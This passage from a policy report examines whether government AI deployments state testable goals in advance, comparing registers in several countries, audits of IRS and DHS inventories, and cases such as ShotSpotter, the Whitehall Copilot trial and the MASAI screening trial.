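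Even a public version would not fully tell claimants whether an assistant shortens their waits. The Act defines the aim of these tests as gathering reliable data and verifying that a system meets the Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, so an assistant could pass without shortening any waits. The Commission has to specify the contents of the testing plan in more detail, and it could use that power to require a main outcome and a comparator. The EU currently requires a stated objective for a test but not for the deployment that follows, while US agencies can skip the assessment for a pilot but need it for deployment.

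### The British and Dutch registers

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to publish records of their algorithmic tools. The government first published it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. Local councils can use it voluntarily.

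A British record explains a tool's purpose better than a European one, because the department has to say in its own words what the tool is for and what benefits it expects. The department also describes the process the tool replaced and the alternatives it considered. The benefits office would have to say how caseworkers handled claims before the assistant arrived, but not how long they took. The section on performance is mostly about technical measures such as accuracy. Departments have to publish records for tools already in use, so a department may know which benefits its tool has delivered before it publishes the record.

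The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. Authorities enter the goal and impact of each algorithm, the considerations for and against using it, the legal basis, how people can intervene, and any impact assessments they have carried out. Ministries committed to registering their high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025, although no general law required it. An entry includes the date the authority began using the algorithm, but the authority supplies that date itself, possibly years later.

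The Netherlands also has a rights assessment, the *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment*, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. A team works through it in discussion, starting with the problem the team wants to solve. The team has to state its main objective and distinguish it from subsidiary ones. The city of Washington never did this for its body cameras. If the algorithm may infringe a right, the team must also consider whether the algorithm is likely to achieve the objective and whether a less intrusive method would be enough. The assessment connects benefit and harm more clearly than any of the other documents, but it only guides a discussion before launch and makes no provision for checking later whether the objective was met.

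### The forms side by side

The table shows what each instrument requires. "Optional" means the form has a place for the information, but a deployer can comply without giving it.

| | US assessment | Canadian assessment | EU rights assessment and registration | EU real-world test | UK record | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Provider's only | Provider's, plus the test's objectives | Yes | Yes |
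| Measure of benefit | Optional | Optional | No | No | No | No |
| Threshold | No | Optional | No | No | No | No |
| Comparator | Existing process | Alternatives considered | No | No | Previous process, described | No |
| Complete before launch | Yes, except pilots | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, before the test | No | No |
| Public access | Inventory and waivers only | Yes | Summaries, for most uses | Only if the provider agrees | Yes | Yes |
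| Old versions stay visible | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Duty to report results | Internal monitoring only | Yes, publicly | No | To the authority only | No | No |

None of the instruments in the table requires a threshold, although the Canadian one invites deployers to set targets. A deployer can therefore comply with any of them without describing a result that would count as failure. The medical registries keep earlier versions of a statement public, but none of these instruments requires a deployer to do so.

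The missing history may do more damage than the missing threshold. Deployers state a purpose on the American, Canadian, British and Dutch forms, and that statement could expose a later switch to staff satisfaction, but only if it is kept. The EU tells deployers to keep their database entries "up to date", which makes sense for informing people about current systems but could erase the original purpose. If the benefits office replaced "faster decisions for claimants" with "better support for caseworkers", its entry would be current and accurate, but a first-time reader couldn't tell that the goal had changed. Journalists and researchers can save copies of public entries, but only if they think to do so before the change.

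Canada's instrument has the most complete set of steps. A department states the expected improvement before launch, publishes the assessment, and later reports on effectiveness. But the directive does not require that report to address the improvement the department stated before launch. A department that promised shorter waits could still comply if its report covered only the quality of its decisions.

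## Do deployers fill these documents in, and does anyone go back to them?

Even a well-designed form can fail in three ways. The benefits office might leave the box for expected benefits empty. It might write "better service for claimants", which almost no result could contradict. Or it might promise to cut its typical wait by 25% within a year, but nobody looks at the promise again. Auditors have mostly counted empty boxes, which are the easiest of these failures to find.

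### Missing statements

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found early on that the US federal inventory was unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the lists of 20 agencies, which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in total. Only five agencies had given complete information on every use, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. In February 2024 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not check whether its entries described AI, and one of its two cybersecurity entries was not AI.

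The most detailed audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the internal list of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The list contained 126 active uses as of June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries omitted how the use would benefit the agency, although the IRS tells its staff to state the expected benefit in terms a lay reader can follow. Sixty-two entries had at least one fault. The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126 tools, which may excuse some of the gaps, but a team already spending money on a tool should have some idea of its purpose.

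Staff cuts in 2025 made the problem worse. The team that oversees the list lost more than three-quarters of its people. It suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, which is reasonable if the list only has to show which tools exist.

Many entries also arrived late. The IRS started 43 of its AI uses before it published its first list in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool for spotting insider threats, which it did not list until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to include. A team that first writes down the expected benefit two years into a project may simply describe what the tool has turned out to do well.

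In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and found only 5% of them in the public Algorithm Register. The low share is less worrying given that the organisations were still experimenting with 167 of the systems and had stopped using another 141. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, and the ministries still had more than a year to register the high-risk ones. A greater concern is that the organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of their systems. The auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

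The British and Canadian figures don't give a rate of compliance, because nobody has counted the systems that should have had a record. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that government bodies had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, the year after the standard became mandatory for central departments. In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University had listed about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government by 2024, while departments had published fewer than twenty impact assessments. But not all of the 300 needed an assessment, and the Canadian directive exempts many older systems.

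US agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. The other uses, about seven in eight, don't need an impact assessment, so the inventory entry may be the only public statement of what they are for. Even the high-impact uses often lacked a finished assessment. The FBI had not completed one for any of its nine high-impact uses when the inventory came out.

### The Homeland Security inventory

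The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows what can happen to such entries afterwards. Agents at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), two of its agencies, use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and compare the photo with government records. If the app finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a larger database. ICE gives people no opportunity to decline, according to a February 2025 DHS privacy document cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even those that match nobody.

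Agents began using the app in May 2025. The public learned of it in June, when the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked ICE email. In September, nine senators urged ICE to stop using the app and asked about its policies. In October, the department told reporters that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". The department first listed the app in its AI inventory on 28 January 2026, eight months after launch.

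ICE was fairly frank in that entry. It was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. It had not finished its procedures for monitoring harm, and it had neither a suitable fail-safe nor a way for people to appeal. WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by early February.

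The entry did not by itself show that ICE had broken the rules, because the April 2026 deadline for high-impact systems had not passed. But the assessment is meant to examine a system before launch, and ICE had been using the app on the street for most of a year.

The department published a revised inventory after the deadline. The new version appears to date from 12 June, although FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* said in July that it had been posted that week. In the revision, the department filled in most of the missing sections on its high-impact systems. For Mobile Fortify, it now stated that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no monitoring results or performance rate (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026)).

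Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July. The revised inventory doesn't show whether the department finished the work on time and published it late, or kept using systems that it should have switched off in April.

By contrast, ICE reclassified its licence-plate tool as a pilot in the revised inventory and deleted everything in the fields on its safeguards, without giving a reason. In January those fields had read "in progress", though ICE had been using the tool since September 2025. The exemption for pilots may have spared ICE the April deadline.

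The label may also be correct, for instance if ICE had cut back its use of the tool, but the department doesn't have to publish the pilot's certificate. The exemption is only partial, so a reader would expect at least some of the fields to be filled in.

FedScoop compared the two versions and found changes to several other entries.

| Entry | January 2026 | Revised version | Reason the department gave |
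|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate analysis (ICE) | In use, safeguards "in progress" | Pilot, safeguard fields deleted | None |
| Mobile identity check for travellers (CBP) | High-impact, safeguards described | Not high-impact, descriptions deleted | None |
| Search of visa applicants' records | High-impact | Not high-impact | Only an advanced search function |
| "Answer Engine" for airport screening | Not high-impact | High-impact, safeguards described | None |
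| Live translation (ICE) | Not yet in use | In use since June 2025 | None reported |
| "AskTSA" assistant for customer queries | In use | Entry deleted | None |

The department did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either version, but it defends its classifications in the inventory. In January it listed 51 uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". For most of the 46, it argued that the AI only supports a decision and is not the principal basis for it. One of them is ELITE, a tool from Palantir that pulls addresses from police records and warrants to help officers find people to deport. The department says officers check the leads before acting on them.

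Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the appeal to human review a fallacy. The objection is partly right, because human approval alone doesn't take a system out of the high-impact class. But each agency decides what counts as a principal basis for a decision.

In October 2026, reporters asked ICE about a $125 million surveillance contract. A spokesperson said that the agency's use of AI is subject to "applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that ICE would check any AI in the contract against the department's AI directive (Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). But a new version of that directive, in force since September, allows the chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses.

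Tom Bowman of CDT objects that the directive requires no outside review of such a waiver, no public notice and no expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the White House's stricter conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. The officer has fairly wide discretion over everything else, including most of what the department writes about its ordinary tools.

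### What an editable register is worth as evidence

Readers could believe ICE when it admitted in the January inventory that an assessment was unfinished, because an agency has little reason to invent that. The department later filled in most of the gaps, and the admission may have helped prompt this.

The inventory was much weaker evidence of what anyone had planned before launch. ICE wrote the Mobile Fortify entry after eight months of use. It listed its translation tool in the same inventory as not yet in use, but later gave a start date seven months before the inventory came out. Someone who relied on the translation tool's January entry would have taken whatever ICE wrote about its benefits for a forecast, when the agency already had months of experience with it.

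Editing can also make a register more accurate. Bowman, who harshly criticized the deletions, praised the corrected translation entry as an example of good disclosure and welcomed the upgrade of Answer Engine. An agency that could never change its entries would have to leave known errors in public view. But the department corrected some entries and emptied others in the same update, and a reader who saw only the new version could not have told the corrections from the deletions. Outsiders discovered the deletions by comparing the new version with the January one.

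FedScoop found changes to safeguards, risk categories, dates and whole entries. It did not report that the department had rewritten any system's purpose or expected benefit, so the case isn't an example of goal redefinition. But an agency that can empty a safeguard field without explanation could just as easily rewrite a purpose.

An audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses of AI that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. The inspector general has also credited the department with issuing AI guidance and appointing a chief AI officer, but warned that weak oversight raises the risk to people's safety and rights (Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*).

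### Vague statements

A complete entry may still be impossible to test. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) nevertheless argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The two assessments differ partly because GAO checked whether the information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford wanted enough detail for the public to judge what each system does to people.

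The entry for Mobile Fortify states a fairly clear purpose. ICE says the app should "solve the problem of confirming individuals' identities in the field", where agents have limited information and must consult several separate systems (MeriTalk). To test whether it does, one would need to know how often the app should identify people correctly, how many false matches are tolerable, and how it should compare with the old method. ICE may not have had such figures, since it said it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app.

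The wording also leaves the task unclear. Confirming an identity usually means checking that someone is who they claim to be. The leaked email of June 2025 told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. Identifying a stranger is harder because the software has to search many records and has more chances to pick the wrong one. WIRED later reported that the app can't verify who people are. ICE could reply that the app still gives agents a useful lead, and the stated purpose would not settle the argument.

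The licence-plate entry is vaguer still. The department says the tool helps investigators "more quickly identify potentially relevant vehicle movements and patterns". The description gives no earlier time to compare "more quickly" with. Because the movements need only be "potentially relevant", almost anything the tool finds would count.

An entry may also cover too much. The IRS developed a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected non-compliance. All three uses share one entry. GAO wanted the IRS to list them separately so that it could weigh the benefits and risks in each setting, but IRS officials disagreed because the uses have a similar goal. All three involve choosing returns to audit, but a research programme succeeds if it accurately shows how taxpayers behave, whereas an enforcement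 unit wants to find people who owe money. A single statement of benefit could hardly serve as a criterion for success in both.

City surveillance laws have produced similar problems. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy on the impact and use of each surveillance technology. In 2022, the city's inspector general for the police criticised these policies for using boilerplate language and for grouping different technologies in one document. The law mainly covers what a technology can do, the rules for using it and how the police protect the data. The police can therefore comply fully without naming a result that would justify keeping a tool.

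### Does anyone go back?

The best figure on follow-up comes from the Dutch audit, which found that organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in regular use (35%) were meeting expectations. The Netherlands Court of Audit suggests that some of these organisations had not set goals in advance. Others may have had goals but not known whether they met them. The figure combines these two groups, which would need different remedies.

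The organisations had not necessarily checked the other 65% properly, since they were reporting on their own systems and could have formed their expectations at any time. They said that 82 (58%) of the 141 systems they had stopped using had performed as expected or better. They gave up on some of these because they lacked the capacity to develop them further. That may have been unavoidable, but whether a system met expectations often seems to have had little to do with whether they kept using it.

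The IRS had no process for checking whether its AI spending contributed to the agency's goals. In 2025 it also cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it, who were best placed to say whether it had done its job. Staff who had used the tool said it had some advantages over the one the agency kept, such as letting them improve its glossary of tax terms. The other tool had its own technical advantages, so the decision may have been right. The IRS has since agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to require reports on how each AI use fits the agency's strategic goals.

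ICE retired a much older system in 2026. Its "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop she guessed it "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". She may well be right, but ICE could also have dropped it because of cost, legal risk or a replacement. After scoring people for seven years, ICE should make its reason public.

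These counts can't show which of the three failures is the most common. Missing statements are the best documented, but the clearest figure, from the IRS, describes a single agency that had just lost much of its oversight staff. The auditors counted the entries that lacked a stated benefit, but they didn't count how many of the other statements could be tested. Vague statements are probably more common than missing ones, because none of the forms requires a threshold and officials gain little by volunteering one. This is an inference from the forms, and confirming it would require reading and grading a large sample of entries.

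Forgotten promises are the hardest to count, because an auditor can show that nobody returned to a promise only if the promise was testable. If few AI deployers set targets as definite as the Dutch housing minister's, an audit will find few broken or forgotten promises, regardless of how the systems perform.

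## Which deployments were judged by goals that moved?

Even when deployers register no purpose, ministers announce one, legislators write one into a law, and companies advertise one on their websites. Anyone can compare those statements with what the same people claimed once results came in. Among five well-known deployments, none shows a change of goal as plain as the one at the benefits office, though a gunshot detector in Chicago comes closest. The goals shifted more subtly in British trials of an office assistant and a French experiment with video surveillance. A police trial in London had two purposes from the start, and the stated goal in the New York subway did not change.

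### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a bang came from and whether it was a shot, company employees check the recording, and the police receive an alert. Chicago was the largest of roughly 100 cities to use it. According to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*, the city had a three-year, $33 million contract, and the sensors covered 117 square miles.

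In 2021, the company's website advertised the system as a way to reduce shootings by helping officers find evidence, take guns off the street and close cases, according to The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned*. This was the provider's marketing rather than a promise by the city, and it dates from about three years after the contract began. But an auditor can count some of the steps it describes.

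The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found evidence of a gun-related crime in about 4,500 cases (9%). The office concluded that the data did not show ShotSpotter to be effective at producing such evidence. *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* (Babwin, 2021) reported a further criticism that if the police had information showing otherwise, their record-keeping was obstructing any meaningful analysis of it.

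The company answered that its system was 97% accurate, a figure that Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) sets against the inspectors' findings. Both numbers could be right, because a microphone may correctly pick up a shot from a car that is long gone when the police arrive. But the 97% depended on police customers reporting mistakes, so an alert that led officers to an empty street counted as correct unless somebody complained. Accuracy also wasn't what the company had advertised, and it is little help to a city that bought the system to solve cases and wants to know whether it does.

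By 2024 the argument for the system had shifted again. Mayor Brandon Johnson had decided to end the contract, and the city switched the system off that September. Aldermen and police leaders who wanted to keep it stressed that it brought officers to wounded people when nobody had called for help. That benefit may matter more than any amount of evidence, but it is separate from gathering evidence, and the inspectors had not measured it.

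The innocent explanation is that ShotSpotter had several purposes from the start. Police forces that bought it had for years mentioned help for victims alongside evidence and arrests. In 2024, after an audit had found little of another of these benefits, help for victims became the defenders' main reason for keeping the system. Without a ranked list of purposes from 2018, an outsider can't tell whether they had moved the goal or were describing the purpose that had always mattered most to them.

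A registered criterion would have helped both sides. The inspectors had no comparator for their 9%, which sounds low. Officers who respond to a phone call about gunfire must often find nothing too. The microphones are doing well if such calls lead to evidence 5% of the time, and badly if the figure is 20%. If the city had named the comparison and a threshold before launch, it would also have known which records to keep. It could have done the same for victims. The sensors covered only part of the city, so it could have compared how long wounded people waited for help in districts with and without them, before and after installation.

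The city extended its ShotSpotter contract to 2023 shortly before the inspectors reported. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* quotes their view that a police department that keeps investing in such technology "should be able to demonstrate the benefit".

### Minutes saved in Whitehall

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The British government gave licences for it to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024 to assess its value.

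The government does not seem to have published a success criterion beforehand. In December 2024, with the trial under way, the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the findings would inform future guidance for civil servants (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2024). On 1 May 2025, a month before the results came out, Clark said more specifically that the government's AI pilots were investigating the "potential impact on productivity and employee satisfaction" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

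The Government Digital Service published the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The officials who ran the trial defined value as improvements in efficiency, task completion rates and user satisfaction. Clark had named satisfaction before publication, so it would be unfair to accuse the government of adding it to rescue a disappointing result. The shift was in how productivity was measured.

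In a survey towards the end of the trial, users estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. They acknowledged that these were users' own estimates and that they could not tell how people had spent the time. The results do not include task completion rates, the second item in their definition of value.

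Ministers went further. A press release of the same day, the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, turned the 26 minutes into the equivalent of giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year. The sum seems to run as follows. Twenty-six minutes a day over a working year comes to 13 days. Multiplied by 20,000 users, that is 260,000 days, and at about 230 working days to the year it makes 1,130 years. (Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so the headline actually undersold the survey.)

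But only 7,115 people had answered the survey, and the calculation assumes that the other 12,900 or so saved as much time. They probably saved less, because only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the total falls to about 900 years. In a note at the foot of the press release, the government disclosed that the savings were self-reported. It also described them as averaged across all 20,000 people, nearly two-thirds of whom had given no estimate.

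The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also shifted from time savings to better service when he inferred from the minutes saved that officials could focus on "delivering faster, more personalised support". In the ministerial statement published as UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), the government said the trial had a "robust methodology" and a "strong impact on time savings". Neither text includes a figure showing that any service became faster.

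The press release does offer an example. A work coach at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), "involved in the trial", used Copilot to help a self-employed customer, who won seven new bookings within a week. But DWP's *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) states that frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access to Copilot during the department's trial. The coach may have used the free version that the department gave all staff in April 2025, in which case the example is about a different product from the one on trial.

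### What two departments found

Two of the participating departments ran their own evaluations, which allow some check on the 26-minute figure. The second, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relied mainly on diaries.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
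| Responses analysed | 7,115 survey answers | 300 diaries | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users |
| Source of the time figures | Users' estimate for a typical day | Users' estimate for each task, plus 11 observed sessions | Self-reports, comparing users with non-users |
| Data from before launch | None reported | None | None |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks | 19 minutes a day |

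For a week, the business department's participants logged how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators then counted as a loss any output that people did not use and any task they did only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours a task to 0.6, and scheduling went from no saving to a loss of 0.6 hours.

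The evaluators also watched a few people work. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, while colleagues without it took more than 41, and the Copilot users did it better. In Excel, Copilot users were slower (25 minutes against 20.5) and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a time saving for that kind of work. The evaluators say these comparisons are weak evidence because there were only 11 sessions, but the results suggest that people can misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

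The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement. The evaluators explained that this "was not a key aim of the evaluation", so they had collected little data on it. Yet "productivity" is one of the three headings in their list of aims, where it covers whether users save time and whether Copilot creates extra work. In the findings, the word means output. The evaluators are candid about this gap, but a minister could still announce higher productivity based only on the time saved.

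Suppose the government had promised that Copilot would save at least 20 minutes a day compared with similar staff who did not have it. The main trial could not have tested this, because it had no comparison group. The DWP figure of 19 minutes, which covers eight routine tasks, would have narrowly missed that target but met one of 15. Despite the analysts' statistical adjustments, that figure still depends on volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have liked the tool more than most. If the promise had concerned output, such as claims decided per caseworker, all three evaluations would have been inconclusive. With a registered criterion, the government would have had to admit that nobody yet knew whether Copilot had met it, instead of announcing a landmark success.

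Australia's government prepared more carefully for its own Copilot trial in the first half of 2024, with an evaluation plan and a survey of staff before they started. But the trial's declared purpose, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, was to explore the "safe, responsible, and innovative use" of generative AI, which almost any trial would achieve.

### Algorithmic cameras at the Paris Olympics

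Of the five deployments, the French experiment began with the firmest statement of purpose. A law of May 2023 allowed the police and transport operators to run software on camera footage that flags events such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a surge in a crowd, without recognising faces. The law limited the purpose to the security of large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk, set an end date of 31 March 2025 and provided for an evaluation committee. The National Assembly's law committee voted to require online publication of the evaluation report, as Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Amendement N° CL201*.

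The law specified the purpose, the period and the evaluator, but not how well the software had to perform. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called the scheme a "pseudo-experiment" the month Parliament adopted it.

The committee found that performance depended heavily on the task and the place. The software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but bad at spotting abandoned objects. In early 2025 a fact-finding mission of the French Sénat concluded that the experiment's conditions did not allow a final judgement, and that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or giving it up.

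The senators nevertheless saw several reasons to prolong the scheme, including unanimous praise from its users, among them the Paris police, the railways and the city of Cannes, and the committee's finding that it did not violate civil liberties. Both points are relevant, but neither is evidence that events had become safer. The users' praise is comparable to the benefits office's staff survey. Members of the Assemblée nationale reasoned similarly in their own report, calling the tool interesting and any assessment premature, and treating that as grounds for an extension.

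The Paris police chief spoke in favour of continuing the experiment in September 2024, months before the committee delivered its report. In 2025 Parliament voted to extend it to the end of 2027 in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill, and legislators then took it up again in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

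The deployer's side has a good defence. Legislators admitted that the evidence was thin, debated the extension in public and proposed a new end date, so by the definitions used so far, the extension is an amendment rather than goal redefinition. More data could also be useful, since few sites had used the software.

The law implied that the cameras' use would end unless someone showed they were useful, but by 2025 the inconclusive results had become an argument for continuing it. A separate criterion for each task could have made the results more useful. If the law had required, for example, that four out of five alerts about abandoned objects be genuine, the government might have dropped that function and kept the ones that worked. A registered statement could also have specified what to do if the results were inconclusive.

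### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and February 2019. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, software compared them with a watchlist, and officers could stop anyone the software flagged. The force called these deployments trials, but it used real watchlists and stopped members of the public.

Two University of Essex academics, Fussey and Murray, observed the last six facial recognition trials. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), they criticised how the force had combined research with operations. Its research plan dealt mostly with technical performance and did not explain how the trials would show whether the technology was useful to the police. Combining the two also put the public in an odd position, because a researcher would see someone who walked around the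 cameras as declining to take part in a study, while a police officer might find the same behaviour suspicious.

In the six trials, the software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers monitoring the system dismissed 16 of them and lost sight of four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, of whom the software had correctly identified eight and misidentified 14.

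The police presented the trials differently. In a May 2019 account published by Parikiaki (2019), the force said that the final trials had led to a number of arrests and that the system made a mistake only about once in a thousand times. That error rate is compatible with the researchers' count because the two use different denominators. If the cameras had scanned 34,000 faces, for example, the 34 unconfirmed matches would be 0.1% of all faces but 81% of all matches. Among the people whom officers stopped, the error rate was 64%.

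All three rates are legitimate. The first matters to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the system is to flag them, while the other two matter more to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. A plan that named the rate in advance would have prevented the argument over whether the trials had gone well. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the force attacked the findings. In January 2020, the force announced that it would start using the technology in regular operations.

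None of this proves that the goal moved. A test of a police tool has to include some police work, and if the aim was to find wanted people, arrests are a reasonable measure. The force seems to have pursued both research and policing from the beginning, so it could answer criticism of the operations by calling them trials and answer doubts about the research by pointing to the arrests. In a registered statement, the force would have had to put one of the two first. If it had chosen policing, it would also have needed a comparison, such as how many wanted people the same officers usually find in a day without cameras.

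### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

The New York subway pilot is a suspected case of moved goals mainly because its results were so poor. In March 2024 Mayor Eric Adams announced that AI-powered weapons scanners would go into some subway stations, where the police would "further evaluate the equipment's effectiveness" (Fortune, 2024). The maker, Evolv, was accused at the time of doctoring test results, which made an independent evaluation more important. When the 30-day pilot began in July, *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI-based weapons detectors on subways* (Offenhartz, 2024) described it as an attempt to keep guns out of the subway.

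The police released their figures in October. They had carried out more than 2,700 scans at 20 stations and found 12 knives and no guns, according to amNewYork's *AI-powered subway weapons scanners found no guns during summer pilot program*. The scanners gave 118 false alarms, in more than 4% of scans. The police spokesperson listed the knives and the false alarms but didn't mention that no guns were found. This was selective reporting rather than a change of goal, and there is no sign that the city later defended the scanners on other grounds.

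The Legal Aid Society's *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns* calls the pilot "objectively a failure". That goes too far, because the pilot was too small to show much about guns. If one passenger in 10,000 carries one, even a perfect scanner has about a 76% chance of finding none in 2,700 scans. The police would have needed about 30,000 scans for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Adams had also hoped to deter violence, and people who know about a scanner may leave their guns at home, in which case finding none could even mean success. The number of guns found would therefore have been a poor criterion, and writing it down in advance might have revealed this before the police spent a month on the pilot. By contrast, a limit on false alarms of, for instance, 2% would have given a clear answer within days.

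### How the goals moved

The deployers in these cases set no precise targets, so they could change their goals without breaking a promise. This makes the changes harder to prove than outcome switching in medicine, where an auditor can compare the paper with the registry. For the same reason, depositing the original statements in an unalterable archive would have achieved little. Even the French law, which came closest to a preregistration, did not define success.

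When results on the outcome were missing or unwelcome, people tended to cite measures of the technology's performance instead. ShotSpotter's makers cited the accuracy of their microphones when asked about evidence, and the London police cited an error rate per face when asked about wrongful stops. Such figures are usually correct and easy to obtain, and providers already have them.

Other evaluations relied on users' opinions instead of measurements, which has become something of a habit in the British government. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports that the evaluators of a later trial of AI coding assistants conceded that participants may have overestimated the time saved out of optimism. They still concluded that the findings "strongly suggest" the tools are valuable. Opinions are worth collecting, especially about whether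 a tool is pleasant to use, but they become a substitute for measurement when the promised benefit could have been measured.

Decisions also tended to come before the evidence. Chicago extended its contract before the inspectors reported, and the Paris police chief wanted to keep the cameras before the committee reported. Washington gave body cameras to the comparison group ten months before publishing its trial. A criterion fixed in advance doesn't constrain someone who decides without waiting for the result.

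Nobody knows how common this is. These deployments are well documented because they attracted the interest of an inspector, a parliament or a pair of academics, largely by being controversial. A deployer that quietly replaced one vague goal with another for an uncontroversial office tool would probably never appear in a list like this one.

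## Has a criterion fixed in advance ever settled a dispute about an AI system?

It has in medicine, where some researchers have tested AI in routine care against an outcome they named at the start. A large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening met its criterion. A British trial of an AI stethoscope did not meet its criterion, but the device's maker still announced a success.

### One radiologist or two?

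European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep this up. AI might make the second reader unnecessary for most women, but screening might then miss more cancers. Sceptics could point to older computer aids, which increased false alarms and costs without finding more invasive cancers.

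The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested the idea on 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, about 92% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above. The radiologists made the final decision on whom to call back.

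The registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), states the purpose loosely, as finding out whether AI "can improve the efficacy of mammography screening". Either less work for radiologists or more cancers found could count as an improvement. The primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was much more specific. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Interval cancers include those that screening missed, and tend to be more aggressive.

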